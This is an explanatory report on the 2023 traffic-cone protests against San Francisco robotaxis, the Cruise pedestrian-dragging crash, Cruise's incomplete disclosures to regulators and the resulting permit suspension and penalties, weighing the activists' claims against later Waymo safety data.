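# Safe Street Rebel's coning campaign after the Cruise crash and permit suspension of October 2023

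## What the coning activists claimed before the crash

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco activist group that opposes cars and campaigns for walking, cycling and public transit. In the summer of 2023, its members protested against robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, by placing traffic cones on the hoods of empty ones. A car with a cone on its hood stopped until someone removed it. The activists called this coning. Two companies ran robotaxis in the city at the time: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and General Motors ended the business in December 2024.

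People who call the activists vindicated may mean that the group was right about robotaxis or that its protest helped cause Cruise's downfall. Either could be true without the other. Testing the group's claims requires looking at what it said before October 2023, when the outcome was still unknown.

### The group and the cone

The group formed in 2021, when the city reopened the Great Highway, a road along the ocean, to cars. It has no leader, paid staff or legal status, and members sometimes learn from the news about actions taken in its name, according to a later profile, Broke-Ass Stuart's *Safe Street Rebel*. In 2022 members stood in front of cars parked in the Valencia Street bike lanes, holding signs that read "So sorry, just a minute". They also put up about two dozen homemade signs at bus stops they thought people would miss. A reporter who spent a July night with the group found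 quite a few tech workers in it (Mission Local, 2023).

Safe Street Rebel discovered coning by accident. A member told the newsletter Disconnect in July 2023 that a couple of them were at Critical Mass, a regular group bicycle ride, when they saw a disabled robotaxi with a cone on it. The group had wanted to take direct action against driverless cars for a while. Cones were all over the city, and a car with a cone on it made a good picture.

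Neither Cruise nor Waymo would tell NPR why a cone stops its cars, according to the NPR story that KQED ran as *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Mission Local said the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency, while Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) said the cone blocks the sensors. On either account, the car is probably stopping to wait for help, as its engineers intended it to do when it cannot interpret a scene. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate who had studied open-source driving software (not Cruise's or Waymo's own), told NPR that developers make such software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, the cars sometimes fail to drive normally when the road is safe.

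As a rule, members tried to leave cars with passengers alone, and they avoided bus stops and the middle of intersections. On the night Mission Local watched, they mistook a Waymo with dark windows for an empty one, and the woman inside swore at them. They then agreed to call out "clear" before acting. They stopped three cars that night and about ten on their best night of the week. NPR put the total at dozens over a few months. That is very few compared with fleets of several hundred cars, as Cruise told *Fortune* for *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). But the group mostly wanted attention. One organizer told NPR about the appeal of "a funny image that could captivate people", in which an ordinary traffic cone defeats billions of dollars of investment.

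### The Week of Cone, and who was in charge of the cars

On July 5, 2023, the group announced a "Week of Cone" ahead of a July 13 vote by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on letting both companies charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Safe Street Rebel gave its followers a "fun way" to fight back, by coning, and a "responsible way", by speaking at the CPUC's meeting. The member who talked to Disconnect said that most people had no idea the vote was happening. But within four days, one of the group's posts had some 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets had asked for interviews.

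A state body held the vote because California splits power over driverless cars between two state agencies and leaves cities almost none. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test and deploy the cars, and it can suspend or revoke that permission if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. The CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers for pay. A robotaxi business needs both permissions. San Francisco has no broad jurisdiction over the cars, as The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* explains, so its transit agency and fire department could object to the CPUC's plans but not block them.

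### Five claims

The group's case is scattered over posts, interviews and its website. Sorted by subject, it comes to five claims.

1. *The cars endanger people in the street.* "As a pedestrian, I am concerned," a member told the television station ABC 7, in words that Futurism relayed. Another, who gave the name "Cone", called the cars "unreliable" and said that residents had become "human guinea pigs", according to Fox LA's *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods*. The group's website backed this up with a list of 266 incidents drawn from news stories and social media. Such a list shows that the cars made mistakes, some of them alarming (they had run red lights, and a Waymo had killed a dog). It cannot show whether they made more of them per mile than human drivers do.

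2. *The companies' safety promises cannot be trusted, and outsiders cannot audit their data.* Cruise and Waymo "promise they'll reduce traffic & collisions, but we know that's not true", the July 5 post read. The member who spoke to Disconnect based this distrust on Uber and Lyft, which had promised less congestion and, in the member's telling, delivered more. The CPUC was now believing similar promises "without seeing proof". On its website the group demanded unredacted data on safety incidents and a better system for reporting them, according to Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?*. City officials had a similar grievance. In City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides dated August 7, they complained that neither company disclosed how often its cars had got in the way of first responders.

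3. *The cars block buses and emergency vehicles.* "They block buses basically every night because they frequently just fail," the member told Disconnect, adding that a stalled car sits with its hazard lights on until a technician comes. Of the five claims this one had the most official support. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had been saying for weeks that robotaxis ran over hoses and blocked engines, and city agencies were keeping counts.

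4. *A state body imposed the cars on a city that had not agreed to them.* "Hell no, we do not consent to this," the group declared in a video. To Disconnect the member complained that voters do not elect the commissioners, who nonetheless get to control what goes on in cities. The facts about who held the power are not in dispute. Whether "the city" had refused is less clear: its agencies had objected, but Waymo alone counted more than 100,000 people who had signed up for its service or were waiting to.

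5. *The cars add surveillance and entrench car use.* The July post called them "a surveillance nightmare", and the website warned of "a city-wide, moving network observing and analyzing everything". In one video, which CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles* quotes, the group accused the companies of partnering "with police to record everyone all the time without consent". On car use, a member who went by "Alex" told the news agency AFP that he saw driverless cars "just as another way to entrench car dominance", in a report that ran as The Star's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*.

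There were other complaints too, about wheelchair access, taxi drivers' jobs, and the particles that tires shed.

The group aimed every claim at both Cruise and Waymo, although the crash and the suspension concerned only Cruise. Its opposition also did not depend on robotaxis being worse than other cars. "We believe that all cars are bad, no matter who or what is driving," Alex told AFP. Someone who holds that view would want robotaxis off the street even if they were twice as safe as human drivers, so evidence about their safety bears on the group's first claim but not on its underlying objection. Cruise pointed this out to reporters, saying that the cone videos came from a local group that opposes cars in general.

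### What the companies answered

Waymo responded to coning more sharply than Cruise did. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists misunderstood how the cars work, that coning "is vandalism and encourages unsafe and disrespectful behavior on our roadways", and that the company would report interference to the police. The spokesperson did not say what the activists had misunderstood. Cruise said that it gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered two million meals to people short of food, and that obstructing its cars interfered with these services and risked congestion.

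Safe Street Rebel denied that coning was vandalism, saying that California law defines vandalism as malicious damage, destruction or defacement, and that a cone does none of these. The accusation was not tested that summer. A police spokesperson knew of no arrests, according to Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023). Still, the members wore masks, and told NPR they wanted anonymity because they did not know whether coning was legal.

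Both companies said that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles with no human deaths or life-threatening injuries. Waymo told AFP that in over a million driverless miles its cars had not collided with a single pedestrian or cyclist, and that in every collision with another vehicle a human driver had broken a rule or behaved dangerously. This was a real argument against the first claim, and some San Franciscans who walked and cycled found it persuasive. But it was too early to rely on the absence of deaths. American drivers kill a little over one person per hundred million miles, so a fleet of ordinary safety could easily cover a few million without killing anyone. Waymo (2023) conceded in a July post by its chief safety officer that no single metric could prove an autonomous driving system safe.

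An obvious objection is that a coned car is itself a stopped car in the road. CarExpert noticed that some of the group's own pictures showed robotaxis stuck in the middle of a street, "precisely one of the complaints activists have made". Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023), a hostile piece, added that freezing a vehicle there could endanger other people in traffic. Even the city's transit agency, which agreed with the group about blocked buses, said it did not endorse any action that might increase the number of disabled cars. Two things weaken this objection somewhat: the rules about bus stops and intersections, which members said made coning "provocative" rather than disruptive, and the speed of the companies' crews, who could arrive within ten minutes, though that is still a long time for a fire engine behind the car.

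### From the delayed vote to the halved fleet

The CPUC had planned to vote by the end of June, but postponed the vote to July 13 and then, in the week of that meeting, to August 10. Safe Street Rebel called the second delay "a sign that our campaign is working". That may be true, but the first delay came before the Week of Cone began, and the fire chief's complaints were in the national press by then.

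At a hearing in the week of the vote, Nicholson told the commissioners, "It is not our job to babysit your vehicles." On August 10 the public spoke for six and a half hours. Some residents called the cars "deathtraps", while others, by Cruise's account, spoke in their favor. The commissioners then approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1, allowing both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour. Until that day Cruise could charge for them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Waymo could not charge for rides at all unless a safety driver was in the car. Taylor (2023), in *Victory for fledgling robotaxi industry*, reported that commissioner John Reynolds, a lawyer for Cruise until 2022, defended the decision on the technology's potential but said "We do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers. The activists had been saying something similar about proof.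 After the vote, the group said that the companies had won "with a captured regulator" and that there would be more cones.

On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to pause the expansion. The next night, shortly after 10 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck collided at Turk and Polk streets in the Tenderloin. The truck was heading to an emergency with its lights and siren on. Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light and the truck had struck it. The car's only passenger went to the hospital with injuries the company believed were not severe.

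The DMV reacted within a day. Fortune reported that the agency was investigating recent "concerning incidents" with Cruise's cars and that, until it finished, the company could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, half of what it had been running. *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that the company agreed to the cut. This first check on Cruise came eight days after its victory, from the DMV rather than the CPUC, which the Week of Cone had targeted.

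By the end of August, Cruise was saying that coning had fallen sharply since the vote. Its spokesperson Hannah Lindow called the protests "tied to that moment", in Carlist's version, and expected them to die down. Andy, a 27-year-old activist, disagreed, saying, "It's definitely not over." Neither Cruise nor Waymo gave figures for how often people had coned their cars, so the decline rests on Cruise's word. Lindow's statement is also hard to trace to its source. Creative Collaboration's *Protesters continue coning GM's Cruise, Waymo vehicles* (2023) reposted part of what looks like the original story on August 28, including Lindow and Andy. Electrek carried the statement the next day without naming the spokesperson. Neither of these reports nor Carlist's names the outlet that interviewed Lindow and Andy.

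## The crash of October 2 and the suspension of Cruise's permits

The DMV's August cap on Cruise's fleet was still in force on October 2, 2023. At 9:29 p.m. that day, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market streets in downtown San Francisco. It was in the curb lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver in the inner lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman then stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

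Most of what the public knows about the next 17 seconds comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. The company and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine their dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, analyzed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024, along with a partly redacted copy of Exponent's analysis. Philip Koopman (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light. If so, the findings that reflect badly on the company are more believable.

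The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk in front of the robotaxi | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane and walks on into the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan | rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked | 17.6 mph |
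| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | falling |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet | 0 |

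The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver "most at fault", though they cited the woman too.

### Why the car hit her, and why it moved again

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman calls this narrowly true, but a driverless car on city streets is bound to encounter problems that others cause, and it has to respond sensibly. The robotaxi did badly before and after the first impact, though the case against Cruise is much stronger for what happened after.

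Before the impact, the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane. Its software had predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks speeding up probably violated California's vehicle code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The code also allows "any other action" that keeps the pedestrian safe, so the violation is debatable. But a slower car would have had more time to react when she came back.

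The software also failed to foresee the Nissan's collision. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths consistent with a crash, but it apparently had no way of representing a crash between two other road users. About a second after the Nissan struck her, the software lost track of her. It then recognized her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, responds that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

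The car issued the command to brake about half a second after the pedestrian entered the lane. Exponent calculated that braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, and that a car tuned to brake more readily will also brake for things that aren't there. In Exponent's view, a human driver could not have reacted fast enough to avoid contact either, although some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing what was happening beside them. The robotaxi may therefore have done no worse than many people would have, but its reaction fell far short of the superhuman ones the industry advertises.

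The dragging is harder to defend. When the car hit the woman, its own body hid much of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, because she was so close. The collision detector wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, and Koopman conjectures that complaints about blocked streets may have been the reason. An error in the car's map also contributed. So the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It had sent a request for help to its remote operators in Arizona, but it was already pulling over by the time they connected, within about five seconds.

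A camera on the car's left side had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that after a collision that may involve a person, the car stay where it is until a human has looked. Koopman also thinks that Cruise took safety drivers out of its cars too early, and that one in this car could have prevented the dragging.

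Some of the car's systems did work. The software treated the unidentified object ahead as a possible pedestrian and braked hard. When the woman's body held the car back and a front wheel began to spin, the software registered a fault in the car's motion and brought it to a gradual stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It also sent its remote operators a video within seconds. But Koopman found no sign that the operators or anyone else working for Cruise called 911. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash.

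### What Cruise knew, and whom it told

Cruise's silence about the dragging was a human failure, separate from the software failure. It began with a partly justified grievance, since early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone and the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. Cruise executives wrote to each other that they were "under siege". They had a 14-second video that proved the Nissan had hit the woman first, and they set out to make that known.

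Contractors at the scene had seen a trail of blood on the street. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's own employees understood that night what it meant. But at 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, told an internal channel of 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed to one of them that the woman had apparently been underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. By then they also had what the investigators call the full video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras.

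Cruise's leaders decided not to correct what the company had told the press. Its communications staff kept showing reporters a 21-second clip that left out the dragging. Well into the afternoon, they also kept saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and CNBC and ABC News published versions of the statement. The head of communications reasoned that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The public seems to have learned of the dragging only on October 6, when *Forbes* reported it, citing Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

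Cruise planned to play regulators the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. At 10:30 a.m. Wood tried this with NHTSA over a poor home internet connection, and the video kept freezing. At least two people present recalled that Wood once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. In the preparatory meeting a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", but nobody brought it up with NHTSA. Even when either Wood or a NHTSA official (memories differ) remarked that a car should never move while someone is trapped under it, nobody from Cruise mentioned that this car had done so.

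Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed its first written report, the one-day report, which a paralegal had drafted and a deputy general counsel had approved. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report left out the pullover maneuver and the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise repeated that account and added that there were no updates. A bad connection does not explain these omissions. The paralegal told the investigators that he had not known about the dragging when he wrote the first report. Only the third report, on November 3, disclosed the dragging. By then the DMV had suspended the permits and General Motors was pressing Cruise to be complete.

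Cruise gave its fullest account to city officials, who had no power over the permits. At 3:30 p.m. it showed the full video to the transit agency, the police and the fire department, this time without technical trouble. The officials had it replayed as many as six times. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting were seeing the video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

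This meeting counts in Cruise's favor, since a company set on hiding the dragging would be unlikely to have shown it to a transit agency that its executives expected to leak. That point is slightly weaker because the employees who argued for showing the video had not watched it yet. But the meeting also makes it hard to believe that DMV officials could have watched the same recording uninterrupted to the end and missed the dragging.

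### Did the DMV see the full video?

The DMV had met with Cruise at 11:30 that morning. The agency said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not mention any further movement, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the complete recording on October 13. Cruise's spokesperson Hannah Lindow told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times" on October 3. The DMV stood by its account, and the California Highway Patrol, whose officials had also attended the meeting, supported it.

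Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. All but one of the Cruise employees who had been at the meeting told the firm that Wood had played the full video. The other employee's recollection matched the DMV's. A forensic check of Wood's computer confirmed only that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, not whether he had played all of it. Right after the meeting, Wood apologized to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues". Some employees recalled that officials were too shocked to keep looking at the screen.

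When Cruise showed the DMV a six-camera video on October 13, an official reportedly objected at once that this was not what they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The full video had nine cameras, so the official's reaction supports Cruise. It suggests that Wood had the right file open on October 3, though not that the video played to the end. Quinn Emanuel similarly concluded that Wood probably played the full video or tried to, and that there was a "significant likelihood" that connection problems kept the regulators from seeing the dragging.

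The firm also called the question of which video Cruise showed "really beside the point", because nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a woman. That seems right. Wood and a colleague recalled that the closest anyone came was mentioning that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", and no listener could have guessed from that phrase that it had dragged someone. According to second-hand accounts, a Cruise employee who had been in the meeting said afterward that "we dodged a bullet".

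Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". It did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators. Because the firm was working for Cruise and heard only Cruise's side, its criticisms of the company deserve more weight than its conclusion about intent.

### The suspension

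On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, which the company needed to serve the public, and its permit to test cars without a driver. The DMV issued a separate *Order of Suspension* (2023) for each permit, in each case citing one ground concerning the cars and another concerning the company's conduct.

The first ground was safety. By moving with the woman underneath, the car had increased her risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV inferred that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. It therefore concluded, for the deployment permit, that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and, for the testing permit, that they posed an unreasonable risk until it knew more. The DMV did not fault the car for speeding up toward the crosswalk or for braking late, and it cited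 no earlier incident in either order.

The second ground was Cruise's failure on October 3 to disclose the pullover maneuver. The DMV treated this as misrepresenting safety information under its deployment rules, and as an omission that made Cruise's testing an unreasonable risk to the public under its testing rules, because it kept the agency from evaluating the cars properly and in time.

Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the DMV's feeling duped than to the crash itself. The timing fits, since the agency had the complete recording for 11 days before it acted, and at a meeting on October 16, during that time, one of its officials accused Cruise of having "misled" them. But the safety ground for the suspension would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging at the outset on October 3, because the car had still driven off with a person underneath it.

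In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV set no end date but said it had given Cruise the steps for getting the permits back. These included explaining what caused the crash and why Cruise had not shared complete data at first, and showing that any changes worked. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Some news reports, including an AP story in Newsday, nevertheless described the license as "revoked". On the day of the suspension, Cruise told reporters it was looking for ways to improve its cars' response to "this kind of extremely rare event", according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

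### The halt, the recall and the penalties

On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so. Three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets, citing the need to rebuild public trust. In November it also stopped its supervised trips in the United States, as Autoblog's *GM Cruise could be sanctioned for misleading regulator over dragging pedestrian* (2023) reported.

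NHTSA had opened its own investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, including the crash. On November 2 Cruise declared a safety defect in its software and filed a recall of 950 vehicles. It acknowledged that the software had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and had pulled the car over when it should have stayed put, and said that an update would have kept the car still on October 2.

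By then the CPUC had also received an incomplete account. On October 3 a Cruise employee had phoned one of its analysts and not mentioned the dragging. The employee says he offered to show the video, but the analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. The CPUC did not get the full video until October 19, after asking for it in writing. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), dated December 1, ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. A CPUC administrative law judge asked why the figure should not be $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the agency had lacked the full details.

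Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, the maximum, and the CPUC accepted it in June 2024. The settlement also required Cruise to send the agency reports of its collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024). The CPUC turned down calls for an independent investigation (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation*, 2024). Quinn Emanuel's report therefore remained the most detailed public account of what Cruise had told regulators. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's CPUC permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, with no date for its return.

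The federal penalties were larger, and both concerned the written reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million over the one-day and ten-day reports. It also accepted at least two years of oversight, during which it had to report regularly on its software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

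In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance program and annual reports to prosecutors, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. In return, the government deferred prosecution for three years and credited Cruise for cooperating and publishing its internal investigation. Cruise's three financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist reported it paid the injured woman.

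The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The two do not quite contradict each other, because a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, and this charge concerned the written report to NHTSA, not the meeting with the DMV. But Cruise can no longer attribute the omission from that report to carelessness.

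## Whether the activists' claims were borne out

### Who spoke of vindication

On the day of the suspension, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu said the DMV's action "vindicates the significant public safety concerns raised by San Francisco" (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). He meant the city's concerns, not the activists'. The city government and Safe Street Rebel had many of the same complaints but wanted different things. Chiu still supported "the promise of this technology" and asked the CPUC for a measured plan based on safety and performance, while the activists opposed the cars however well they drove. The San Francisco Fire Department was more restrained than Chiu, writing in *DMV Suspends Cruise Autonomous Vehicle Permits in San Francisco* (2023) that it knew no more than the DMV had announced and appreciated the agency's concern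 for public safety.

Defector's *San Francisco's Robotaxi Fleet Halved After Horror Crash* (2023) called Cruise's failure "no surprise" and noted that city officials had long doubted the cars' safety. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Wait, the DMV Cares About Public Safety?* welcomed the suspension but took no position on robotaxis in general. Neither article mentions coning.

Safe Street Rebel came closest to claiming victory in August 2023, before the crash. After one driverless car had sunk into wet cement and another had collided with a fire truck, an organizer told NPR, "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," according to the transcript on LAist. No statement by the group about the suspension has been found, though its social media posts from that fall may include one. Few others, if any, appear to have said outright that the suspension proved the coners right.

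The way the press described coning did change. In July 2023 Taylor wrote in *Fortune* that San Franciscans were "sabotaging" robotaxis, and in August Fortune (2023) called coning a "prank". In February 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that residents had "protested autonomous vehicles" with cones. *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023), an NPR review published by Michigan Public, went further and treated the cones as an early sign of trouble. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, told NPR that once people start putting cones on your cars, "this isn't going to come out your way".

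This is easy to overstate. NPR had already called coning a protest in August, in the story that KQED ran. *Fortune*'s milder wording appeared in an article about a crowd that had just destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco, which makes coning look harmless by comparison. Defector republished an essay on the same incident that listed coning in "a series of escalations" against self-driving cars. Cummings was talking about public hostility and did not offer the cones as evidence of how the cars drove.

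### Danger to people in the street

The crash bears out the activists' claim that Cruise's cars endangered people. One of the cars drove off with a woman underneath it, and the DMV concluded that they were not safe for the public. There are several objections to drawing broader conclusions from the crash, some stronger than others.

Cruise stressed that a human driver had hit the woman first. Koopman replies that the Nissan's driver had no part in the dragging, and that blaming other road users does not relieve a robotaxi's designers of the duty to reduce risk. His argument seems decisive for the dragging but weaker for the first impact, which many human drivers could not have avoided either.

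A better objection is that one crash can't show whether Cruise's cars hurt more people per mile than human drivers did. In the City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), a letter to NHTSA dated August 17, transportation officials had already written that driverless cars had covered too few miles for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers. Koopman also says that a major crash is not in itself a reason to stop developing the technology. But the case against Cruise's cars didn't depend on their injury rate, because the crash exposed a defect in software that the whole fleet used. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to fix it.

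Streetsblog San Francisco argued that a human driver who had dragged the woman and then said "I didn't see her" would probably have faced no charges and been back on the road the next day. California's drivers kill over 4,000 people a year, and many dangerous ones keep their licenses. This is a strong complaint about how the state treats human drivers, and Streetsblog wanted the DMV to be stricter with them, not more lenient with Cruise. The cases also differ because taking away one person's license removes one bad driver, whereas any Cruise car could have repeated the same mistake.

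The most serious objection is that the DMV did not suspend Waymo, and the group had made all of its claims about Waymo as well. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to test the claim about danger properly. The company counts over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, about 82 million of them in the Bay Area. It calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55 crashes.

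The detailed rates that Waymo published for San Francisco cover the period through March 2026:

| Crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.03 | 0.44 | −93% |
| Any reported injury | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.31 | 2.13 | −85% |

Across all five areas, Waymo's cars had six injury crashes involving pedestrians in that period. Human drivers would have had about 81.

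Waymo made these comparisons itself. It counted its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. For the human rate, it used police records and mileage data from the places where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to police. It made no such correction for the other two rows of the table, so those rows probably make human drivers look safer than they are. Other researchers can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

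The comparison has limits. The human drivers in it include drunk ones and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would do better than the average. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap of 90%. In a statement published by Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said that the consistency of the results from city to city supports the conclusions.

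If the activists meant that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, the evidence on Waymo now weighs heavily against them. Their 2023 claim that residents were "human guinea pigs" was better supported. Koopman thinks the many incidents with emergency crews had given Cruise ample warning that it had removed its safety drivers too early. Cruise had its own study, which reported that its cars had 74% fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers, according to Michigan Public, but even if that figure was right, the cars had a defect that nobody outside the company knew about.

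### Trust in the companies

The activists' distrust is the best supported of their claims, again with respect to Cruise. The company left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA and later admitted submitting a false record. Safe Street Rebel had not predicted anything so specific. Its distrust came from the broken promises of Uber and Lyft, and its July post was about traffic and collisions. But it had asked for unredacted data on safety incidents, and the city's letter to NHTSA, written six weeks before the crash, gives some idea of what information outsiders lacked.

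Cruise and General Motors had asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a planned robotaxi without human controls, from some vehicle standards. In the public version of their answers to the agency, they blacked out how many times per thousand miles crews had to retrieve a car, how long the crews took to arrive, and when Cruise would contact local authorities. For stops that did not require a retrieval, Cruise gave NHTSA only about six weeks of data, because it did not keep those records for long.

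The city also caught Cruise changing its explanation for why ten of its cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood in August 2023. Cruise first blamed a music festival miles away for overloading the phone network, then said days later that a pedestrian had touched one of the cars. City officials replied that the cars had stopped on two different streets, which a pedestrian touching one car did not obviously explain.

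It is debatable how far this extends to Waymo. Koopman told NPR that the whole industry had used the same talking points as Cruise, so that "if one of them is discredited, it discredits the entire industry". That explains why people might distrust Waymo, but it isn't evidence that Waymo hid anything. According to Michigan Public, neither company had released the raw data behind its safety studies at the end of 2023, so it was fair to demand data from both. Waymo has since released much of the crash data, but its safety comparisons do not cover cars that stop and block a street without hitting anything.

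### Blocked streets and emergency crews

The crash provides almost no evidence for or against the claims about blocked streets, and the DMV's orders did not mention them, but several groups had been counting blockages. Most of the figures come from the city's letter. The size of Safe Street Rebel's catalogue comes from Michigan Public, and the fire department's total for both companies comes from *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

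| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| City transportation agency | Incidents with driverless Cruise cars, from public and staff reports | 431 by August 16, 2023 |
| Fire department | Written reports of Cruise cars interfering with its crews | More than 43 by August 16, 2023 |
| Fire department | Incidents with robotaxis of both companies | 74 |
| Bus and train operators | Incidents with Cruise cars | About 2 a month in 2023 |
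| Cruise | Unexpected stops after which staff had to retrieve the car | 177 from January 1 to July 18, 2023 |
| Safe Street Rebel | Incidents it had catalogued | Over 500 by the end of 2023 |

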